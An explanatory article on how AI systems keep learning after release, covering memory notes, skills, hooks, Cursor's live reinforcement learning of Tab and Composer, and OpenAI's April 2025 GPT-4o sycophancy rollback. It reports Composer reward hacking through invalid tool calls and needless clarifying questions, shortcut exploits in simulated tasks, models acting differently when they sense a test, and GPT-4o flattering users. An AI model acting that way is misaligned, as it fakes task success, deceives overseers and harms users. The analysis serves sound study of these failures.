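# How AI systems keep learning after release: memory, skills, feedback and oversight

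## What can change in an AI system after release

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop adjusting the weights before they release the model. But people use the model as part of a larger system, in which software supplies it with text, runs the commands it writes and keeps files from one conversation to the next. All of this can change while the weights stay the same. Developers call such a system an agent when it carries out tasks over many steps, editing files or searching the web as it goes.

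Runtime learning is a lasting change in an AI system's behaviour caused by its experience in use. An agent that notes a customer's preference and follows the note a week later has learned in this sense. So has a model whose developer retrains it overnight on the day's conversations. Researchers use the terms "continual learning" and "self-evolving agents" for much the same thing. Such learning can make a system more useful, but it also complicates safety testing, because companies and governments mostly test a system before release, and the results describe the system as it was then.

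### The usual release cycle

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the standard sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. The developer trains the model and saves one version of its weights, called a checkpoint, which nobody alters afterwards. Evaluators at the company or a government institute test the checkpoint for useful and dangerous abilities, and the company releases it unchanged to the public. The company makes improvements in batches, by collecting feedback and then training, testing and releasing a new version. Because training and use never overlap, users get the same model that the evaluators tested, and the evaluation holds until the next version.

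The weights of deployed models are still typically fixed, according to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 683 papers. Exceptions include the coding models that the software company Cursor retrains several times a day.

Users quickly notice that a frozen model doesn't retain their corrections. The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that makes the same mistake after its user has corrected it a hundred times. This happens because a frozen model's output depends on its weights, which don't change, and on its context, which is the text the model works from when it produces an answer. Suppose a software team stores every time in UTC, the world's reference clock, but its assistant keeps writing code that stores local time. When a developer corrects it, the correction becomes part of the context, and the assistant writes UTC for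 the rest of the session. The software starts the next session with an empty context, so the assistant is as likely to use local time as it was before the correction.

### Five places to keep a correction

Researchers divide an agent into parts in slightly different ways. *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that learn, separates the fixed model from everything changeable around it, namely prompts, memories, skills, tools and configuration. Separating five parts makes it easier to trace a correction about UTC.

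The context is the least durable of them. The developer can type the rule again every morning, which works and is tedious.

A memory store holds notes outside the model, which an agent writes in one session and can read in later ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can save a user's correction as a plain text file on that user's machine. At the start of each conversation, the software loads an index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the agent opens longer notes when it needs them. If the index includes the line "this project stores times in UTC", the model will usually use UTC, although its weights are unchanged and it would still tend to use local time without the note. Anthropic warns that the model treats notes as context and may fail to follow them, especially if they are vague or contradict each other. A note also has to be retrieved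 when it is needed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats forming, revising and retrieving a memory as separate operations, any of which can go wrong.

A skill is a saved procedure, written as instructions or code, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In Anthropic's Claude Code, skills are text files that load on command or when they seem relevant. The UTC rule is too small to be its own skill, but it would fit as one step in a skill for adding a table to the team's database. The team could also give the agent a tool, such as a short program that returns the current time in UTC, so that the agent doesn't have to write time-handling code and risk getting it wrong.

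The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, tools, memory and permissions. Of the four changes outside the weights, only a change to the harness enforces the rule against storing local time. Claude Code, for instance, lets a team attach a "hook", a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each code change is saved. A hook could reject any code change that stores local time, so the faulty code would no longer get through even if the model kept writing it on the first attempt.

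Finally, the model's developer could train the correction into the weights. The model would then need no reminder, and the rule would take up no room in the context. But Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that changing even a single fact in the weights risks side effects on other abilities, and that knowledge spread over billions of numbers is hard to audit. The correction would no longer be a line of text that someone could read or delete. An adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model, can at least keep the change separate. People who build these systems disagree about whether lasting lessons belong in text or in weights.

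### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort these mechanisms by where the change sits.

| Level | Where the change sits | How long it lasts | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. In context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | A long chat; an agent working through one task |
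| 2. In storage | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Chatbot memory; skills; a searchable collection of documents |
| 3. In parameters | The weights, or the way the system's models are connected | Across sessions | Weight updates from use; an agent that modifies its own architecture |

Many systems combine levels. The classification leaves out one-off retraining by a customer and the release of a new version by the developer, since neither is continuous or automatic.

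Pacchiardi and colleagues also express the idea mathematically. Here z is the system's internal state, meaning everything it carries forward (earlier messages, notes, weights and settings). The system's answer to an input x is a random draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), which depends on both z and x. In a "frozen system", which doesn't learn at any level, z never changes, so the same question produces the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. This is a stricter condition than having a frozen model, whose weights are fixed but whose notes may change a great deal. When a system learns, z changes, and the same question can later produce a different distribution of answers.

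Sources disagree about which changes count as learning. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for self-evolving agents, excludes any agent that resets after each task, however well it reasons within one, which rules out the first level. The abstract of the *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is stricter and calls adaptation through prompts, memory and tools merely apparent, in contrast to "genuine internal learning". That standard is too strict for questions of safety, because a bad note in memory can lead an agent to delete the wrong files even if its weights haven't changed. Runtime learning, as a lasting change in behaviour, starts at the second level.

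### The update rule

A single formula covers the second and third levels. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, adapt it from Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*:

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

The subscript i counts tasks. θᵢ (theta) stands for all the agent's changeable components as it begins task i, which are its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it does things). Elsewhere in machine learning, θ often means the weights alone. τᵢ (tau) is the record of the task, a sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. rᵢ is the feedback, which may be a score, a written criticism or a plain outcome such as a failed test. It may come from outside or from the agent's assessment of its own work. The function f is the update mechanism, the procedure that turns θᵢ, τᵢ and rᵢ into θᵢ₊₁, the components with which the agent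 begins task i+1.

In the UTC case, τᵢ contains the request and the code the agent wrote, rᵢ is the developer's objection, and f is the routine that turns an objection into a note. θᵢ₊₁ is then θᵢ with one more line in memory. If f always returns θᵢ unchanged, the agent does not learn.

Each result feeds into the next update, so a lesson from the third task can still affect the three-hundredth. The lesson also affects which actions the agent takes, and therefore which records it later learns from. Two copies of one agent gradually become different when given to different users. The function f can itself change. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls systems where this happens self-referential, because the agent can rewrite part of the procedure by which it learns.

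Shao and colleagues say the designer aims to choose the f that gives the highest total utility over all tasks, where utility usually means performance. The formula has no separate term for whether an update is safe or whether anyone permitted it. A designer could include safety and permission in utility, but the usual measures of task success leave them out.

### Six steps from experience to release

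Chen and colleagues fill that gap by breaking f into stages. The agent acts, receives feedback and generates a set of candidate updates. A selection step then weighs each candidate on two separate counts, an estimate of its usefulness and the evidence that it is safe and authorised, with "no update" always among the options. Only after that does the system commit the chosen update, revise it, ignore it or put it in quarantine. Add a way back, and the result is a loop of six steps that fits systems as different as a folder of notes and a nightly training run:

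1. Capture experience. The harness keeps the conversation in which the developer objected to local time.
2. Judge it. Somebody or something decides whether the objection was right, and whether it holds for the whole project or for one file.
3. Make an update. The agent drafts a note, or a training process computes new weights.
4. Test the update at a gate, a check or review that it must pass before it takes effect.
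5. Release it, so that later sessions run with the change.
6. Roll it back if it does harm, returning the system to an earlier saved state.

Real systems often merge or skip steps, and the gate varies most. When Claude Code saves a note for itself, such as the UTC rule, the model decides what is worth keeping and writes it down without a human check, though the user can inspect or delete the file afterwards. A team can also put the rule in a project file that everyone's agent reads. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* recommends giving that file a named owner and reviewing changes to it like code changes. With that review, a person checks the rule before it enters the system.

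*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) argues that storing a record is not enough for learning, because the agent has to reuse it, and that a claim of reliable improvement requires evaluating the updated agent. For the UTC note, the gate should therefore give the agent a new task that involves times and check the code, then give it some unrelated tasks to see whether anything else changed. Chen and colleagues observe that passing shows only that the update met the controls in force at that step, which may omit things that users need.

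How to undo a change differs just as much between parts of the system. A user can undo a note by deleting it, provided nothing else has copied it. Undoing a weight update usually means restoring an earlier checkpoint, which also discards anything useful the model learned afterwards.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Changes at the third level are especially prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities as it learns new ones. Training on new examples adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those examples. The model's older abilities depend on the same weights, and nothing in the new examples preserves them. A model trained heavily on one team's code may get better at that code but lose some of its skill in another programming language. Gao and colleagues, citing work that goes back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, describe a trade-off between stability, which is keeping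 what the model knows, and plasticity, which is acquiring something new. A common remedy is replay, in which the developer mixes stored older examples into the new training.

Existing remedies for forgetting are only partial. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* found that models trained with several leading methods still forgot substantially when training on a new task began, and then recovered. This temporary drop is called the stability gap. A developer who releases updates at short intervals could plausibly ship a version that has not yet recovered. *Teaching AI to learn*, a piece of journalism from Transformer, reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. Models could also forget their training to refuse harmful requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that this training is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing separating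 it from the rest.

The second level avoids this problem because notes do not overwrite weights, but a milder one arises when the notes grow long. Anthropic advises keeping a project file under 200 lines because longer files take up context and the model follows them less well. A UTC rule on line 640 may have little effect, even though it is still in the file.

### Learning for one user and learning for everyone

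Learning within a session concerns one user. At the other two levels, Pacchiardi and colleagues note, a system can either learn separately for each user or pool the experience of many into one shared update. Claude Code offers several such settings for text alone. The agent's own notes stay on one machine, and the project file is shared with the whole team along with the code. An organisation can also install a file that applies to every user on its machines, and developers cannot exclude it with the setting that skips other instruction files.

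By default, millions of people share one set of weights, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, has no parameter-level mechanism to tell them apart. Separate adapters for different customers can get around this, but they create more versions to store and test.

Pooling what a system learns from many users exposes errors sooner and gives the developer a single updated system to examine, but it also spreads a bad lesson to everyone. If each user's agent learns separately, a mistake stays with that user, but the number of systems to check grows with the number of users. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a system after every step when it adapts often and differently for each person. Privacy is another reason to keep learning separate, since a note about one customer's habits may not belong in another customer's session.

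Moving a lesson from one setting to the other is risky. Chen and colleagues argue that a good record can become unsafe when the system gives it more authority, or applies it more widely, than the conditions under which it was valid justify. For example, the UTC rule is correct for the team that wrote it, but if it became the default for every customer, it would put the wrong hour on a school's timetable.

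## Training on user behaviour several times a day: Cursor's coding models

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, has retrained two of its models, Tab and Composer, several times a day on the behaviour of the people using them. Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it. The editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

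### When Tab should stay silent

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. It predicts what the user will do next, and if its confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key. By September 2025 the model was handling over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

Wrong suggestions distract people. Even a perfect model often couldn't tell from the code so far what a programmer is about to do, and in those cases it is best to show nothing. One solution is to filter suggestions. In 2022 a programmer found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, did this with a small separate model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%.

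Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so Cursor trained it with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model tries actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well.

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

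0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

| Chance of acceptance | Reward from acceptances, per 100 shown | Reward from rejections, per 100 shown | Average per suggestion | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 | 90 × −0.25 = −22.5 | −0.15 | Show nothing |
| 25% | 25 × 0.75 = 18.75 | 75 × −0.25 = −18.75 | 0 | No difference |
| 40% | 40 × 0.75 = 30 | 60 × −0.25 = −15 | +0.15 | Show it |

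Showing nothing always earns 0, which is better than the expected reward for a suggestion with a 10% chance of being accepted but worse than that for one with a 40% chance. The threshold depends on the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would have lowered it to 10%, and users would have seen many more suggestions. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there.

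### The policy gradient

Training still needs a way to get from these scores to changes in the weights. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, where "policy" means the model considered as a rule for choosing actions. The method rests on this equation:

∇θ J(θ) = E[ ∇θ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

- s is the state, which here is the user's code at the moment of the request.
- a is the action, either a particular suggestion or no suggestion.
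- θ here means the model's weights alone.
- π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with those weights takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward, such as 0.75.
- J(θ) is the average reward the model earns across its users' requests.
- ∇θ is the gradient, a list with one number per weight, which gives how fast a quantity rises as that weight increases.
- E is an average over the states that users bring and the actions that the model takes in them.

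The left side is the direction in which to change each weight so that the average reward goes up. Cursor can't calculate this directly, because the reward depends on what programmers do, but it can record or compute everything on the right side. For each suggestion, the training software works out which changes to the weights would have made that suggestion more likely, then multiplies those changes by the reward. An acceptance moves the weights in that direction, and a rejection moves them the opposite way by a third as much. The logarithm stops common suggestions from dominating just because they come up more often.

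When Tab shows nothing, it earns a reward of 0, which doesn't directly change the model. The model learns to stay silent indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible actions in a given state add up to one. When rejections lower the probability of a suggestion, the probability of showing nothing rises. Jain presumes that the model learns to estimate the chance of acceptance internally, but nobody explicitly trains it to do so.

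The method also depends on some randomness in Tab's suggestions, because the model can only learn about suggestions that people see. Once Tab has nearly stopped making a certain kind of suggestion, training gets little evidence that might bring that kind back.

### Why the data must be fresh

The average in the equation covers actions that the model takes with its current weights. Researchers call data from those weights on-policy. After a single update, Cursor has a new model, but its data comes from the old one. Suppose the old model offered a certain completion half the time and the new model offers it a tenth of the time. The old data then contains that completion five times too often, so averaging over it no longer gives the right direction for updating the new model. To get on-policy data, Cursor has to release the new model and see how users respond.

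Fast release is therefore part of the training method. Jain said that releasing a checkpoint and gathering enough user responses for the next update took Cursor between an hour and a half and two hours. At the time, most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released a new model every few months.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49, down from 70. The gain was fewer interruptions, as Cursor intended. Jain doesn't give the actual acceptance rate, or separate the effect of this training from any other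 differences between the two models.

A month later, an outside team, RLinf, tried to reproduce the method in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). Its plug-in records a rejection if the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. But the team had too few real users, so an AI model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the completions from 0 to 10. Training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 4.5 to 6.9 on 1,000 test samples, above the 6.5 scored by a model from the same family with 32 billion weights. This is decent evidence that the algorithm can raise a score, but it doesn't show how programmers would react, because an AI judge took their place.

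### One Composer cycle

Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Composer models learn most of their skills in simulated coding environments, where a mistake wastes only computing time.

However, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulation falls short mainly in imitating the user. Software can imitate a programmer's computer quite closely, but it is much harder to imitate the programmer, who reads the result, objects and changes the plan. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes tell that its environment is fake, and then behaves differently than it does in production.

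So Cursor follows the simulated training with training on live use, which it calls "real-time RL". One cycle goes as follows:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor's data pipelines turn the responses into reward signals. Cassano describes looking for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. Asked about the reward used in Composer 2's simulated training, Cassano declined to answer, and Cursor has published only fragments of the live one.
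3. The training software calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting that leaves the choice of model to the editor.

The whole process takes about five hours. The last step is to update the model in every data centre that runs it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, Cursor's infrastructure supplier, explains in the same interview that each training step changes only some of the weights, so the system can send just the differences and rebuild an exact copy at the other end. The differences might be a twentieth of the size of the full model, which is about a terabyte and would be slow to send. Sending them and rebuilding the model usually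 takes under a minute, plus a pause of perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights.

The fourth step is to test each new version for regressions before release, and it has to be quick. Jackson and colleagues name one benchmark but don't give the threshold at which a regression counts as significant. They don't mention safety tests or a procedure for going back to an earlier checkpoint. If each version only has to be about as good as the last, declines too small to fail the test could add up over many releases. Outside evaluators would struggle to help because, at one release every five hours, more than thirty newer versions would be out by the time a week-long evaluation finished.

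Live training is also inefficient. In a simulation, Dzhulgakov says, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows precisely which were better. A real request produces a single attempt, and the user's reaction depends on much besides its quality, so Cursor needs very large batches of data for each update. In simulated training, Cursor keeps its chips busy by allowing data from slightly older versions of the model. In live training, it requires on-policy data, which is generated by the current version, or something very close to it, and the chips sit idle while the data comes in. Jackson and colleagues consider the idle time worthwhile because older data raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

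Cassano also points out that live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback on it.

### The A/B test of Composer 1.5

Cursor measured the effect on an earlier model, Composer 1.5, with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results.

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
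| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but they are hard to judge because Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, and don't define how long an edit must last to count as persisting. It also isn't clear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points, or whether the test covered one five-hour update or the total effect of many.

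A change this small is hard to distinguish from chance without a large sample. Suppose 80% of edits persisted before and the improvement is relative, so that the rate rose by about 1.8 percentage points. With 1,000 edits in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about that size. With 100,000 in each group, the improvement would be ten times the typical chance difference. The larger sample seems more likely given how many people use Cursor, but the company should have published the sample size.

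Two other problems would remain even with a bigger sample. People who wait less may complain less, so the drop in latency could account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. The share of edits that persist can also rise either because the model edits better or because it avoids difficult edits, as Composer once learned to do. Telling these apart would require knowing how often each version made an edit, which Cursor doesn't report for this test.

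### Two reward hacks

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training. In both, the model found a way to score zero on tasks where an honest attempt would probably have scored less than zero. Tab's designers deliberately let it score zero by making no suggestion, since that is often the right choice for a tool that interrupts people, but an agent given a task should usually attempt it.

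The first case involved tool calls, the structured commands with which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so these examples couldn't lower the reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing some task. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call effectively earns 0. Training discouraged genuine attempts but not invalid calls, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor noticed the problem. Cursor fixed it by keeping the invalid calls in the data and counting them as failures.

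In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so Composer couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Some of these questions were useful, since Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward included no penalty for asking too many. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the edit rate stabilised.

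Cursor has not published the new reward function, which must have been harder to design than the first fix, a penalty for broken tool calls. Broken tool calls are always mistakes, so penalising them is safe. If Cursor penalised every question, Composer would start guessing what users meant and editing too readily. The reward function has to distinguish needless questions from necessary ones, and often only the user knows whether a question was necessary.

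### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the chain that collects, converts and scores the data. But they argue that it is also harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing beyond the benchmark exposes it. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done. If the reward captures what they want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw that developers can fix.

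That condition fails in a reward hack, because the reward doesn't capture what users want. Users who received a broken tool call got no help, but this didn't affect the training because Cursor had discarded the example. Needless questions may well have irritated users, but any irritation that reached the reward was too weak to stop the trend, and Cursor's monitoring stopped it instead.

Cursor's later work also undercuts the claim about simulation, because it shows that a developer can build a check beyond the benchmark into simulated training. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and had the model rebuild it. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file and decoded its format to recover the signature of a deleted function (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable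 form of a program, to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Both solutions earned a high score, but Cursor detected them with AI agents that monitor the training.

I think a weaker version of the argument is right. Real users provide evidence that no simulation contains, such as whether they keep the code, rewrite it or give up on the product. A developer can use that evidence to catch a reward hack by tracking measures that the reward doesn't include. But customers have to put up with the bad behaviour until the developer catches it, and Dzhulgakov says this is why a model needs to meet a much higher minimum standard before it learns from real people.

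Users also can't react to faults they don't see. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so code with a security hole that surfaces a month later would get the same reward as sound code. People also sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them, as OpenAI found with thumbs-up feedback in ChatGPT.

### Longer tasks

The five-hour cycle suits an agent that gets user feedback within the hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours at a time. Feedback would then come less often but be clearer, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. Cassano says Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle while it worked out the right training settings, and would later have to lengthen it again. On-policy training has to wait for the current version to finish its tasks, so an eight-hour task can't contribute to an update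 made after five hours. Longer cycles would also give testers more time with each version.

In a long task, it is also harder to tell which steps helped or hurt, because one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor addressed this when training Composer 2.5. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor goes back to that point and inserts a hint into the context, such as a list of available tools. The hint lowers the probability the model gives to the wrong tool and raises that of a valid replacement. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only, which moves the correction from the context into the weights.

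Cursor's announcement of Composer 2.5 presents this as part of its RL training and doesn't mention real-time RL. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, which describes a model for long-running agents that Cursor and SpaceXAI released in August 2026, doesn't mention real-time RL either. Its training section covers examples generated by an earlier model and a wide range of RL tasks. It is therefore unclear whether the five-hour cycle has continued under SpaceX.

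### Other companies, and models for one organisation

Other developers use live behaviour more cautiously. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, adjusted the training reward for its bug-checking agent, SWE-check, to match how people behaved in internal trials, including how long they took to switch away after starting it. It later gave a small group of users an unfinished checkpoint of a coding model, SWE-1.6. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that this checkpoint overthought problems and checked its own work excessively, faults that a standard coding benchmark didn't capture. The company planned to use the group's feedback to tune the model, and later released SWE-1.6 to everyone as a named version.

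AI Engineer (2026) describes a similar separation in an account of a talk at its World's Fair conference. An outer loop collects user feedback and A/B results, which developers use to write better tests and harder training problems. An inner loop then trains the model on those problems. User behaviour still shapes the model, but people decide how to use it before it affects the weights. This is slower, since a new model has to wait for another training run.

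Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code may follow unusual conventions. Live training suits this in principle, because a model that learns only from one company's programmers will pick up that company's habits. But each Composer update uses billions of tokens because the signal is so noisy, and most companies would take far longer than five hours to produce that much data. Cursor did not mention a version for one organisation in either of its later model announcements.

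Companies can now buy tools to train models this way themselves. Fireworks AI advertises a loop in which AI judges score a customer's production traffic and the scores are used to train the model. Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, in public preview, lets a company capture its own agents' logs and use them to train a model whose weights it can download. Snowflake's example is a customer service agent that learns when to call the billing system and when to hand a case to a person. The agent earns rewards for solving the problem, following company policy and keeping costs down. A company that builds this loop also takes on the problem Cursor had with clarifying questions. If an agent loses reward for cases it fails to solve but not for cases it hands over, it will learn to hand over the difficult ones.

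## When user feedback misleads: OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Unlike Cursor, which trained its model continuously, OpenAI updated GPT-4o periodically, with five major updates in about a year. It trained this one partly on users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Learning from those ratings still involved the same steps as in any system that learns from use, and none of OpenAI's checks stopped the update before release.

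### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged more serious effects than flattery, including answers that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse.

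Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to the context of each conversation. This was quick because it didn't change the model's weights, but a new system prompt changes a model's behaviour less than further training does. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults across the service. Free users got the old version first, and on Tuesday OpenAI was still restoring it for paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

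The restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates, including that one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only about five days, so those cases can't simply be attributed to it.

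### How a new reward can change the winner

OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning, using a weighted combination of several reward signals. Some score whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

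An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone asks about a bad business idea, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. Users' ratings go the other way, 0.40 and 0.90. If the ratings get a fifth of the weight, the total reward is:

0.8 × main score + 0.2 × user rating

Suppose OpenAI makes a second change, perhaps to the training data, that raises the main signal's score for the flattering answer from 0.60 to 0.70.

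| Illustrative training set-up | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| User ratings added | 0.72 | 0.66 | Candid |
| Second change only | 0.80 | 0.70 | Candid |
| Both changes | 0.72 | 0.74 | Flattering |

Someone who tested each change separately would find that the candid answer still won, and would miss the reversal. OpenAI gives a similar account of its update, saying that it tested many adjustments independently, that each looked beneficial, and that it then combined them. In this example, giving the ratings a weight above about 29% would also reverse the result without the other changes.

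OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company has published neither the model's weights nor an experiment that retrained the model without the ratings. Other causes may have contributed. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In its longer account, OpenAI doesn't discuss that message as a cause. It does say that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

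It is also unclear how new this use of the ratings was. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used them this way before, since it had collected them for years (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. The change may have been a separate reward based on the ratings, or the weight OpenAI gave them.

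### Four checks before release

**Offline tests.** OpenAI ran the candidate model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, and its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

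Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI's experts had identified the fault before release.

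The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. These tests weren't built to find the harm a sycophantic model can do to an ordinary user asking an ordinary question. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but mostly used the results to track progress.

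In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The winning version, called HH internally, got better reactions, and its users were more likely to return each day.

The A/B test shared a bias with the training, so it wasn't independent evidence. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, their ratings reward flattery during training and then raise the flattering model's score in the test. A larger sample would only have measured the same preference more precisely. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed to measure something the ratings didn't reward, such as how often the model endorsed a false claim.

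OpenAI then had to weigh good test results against the unease of some of its experts, and it released the model because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the experts. That seems right, since the experts were the only check that didn't depend on OpenAI choosing the right thing to measure in advance.

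### What OpenAI has changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to weigh hands-on testing more heavily, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first statement, it had said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

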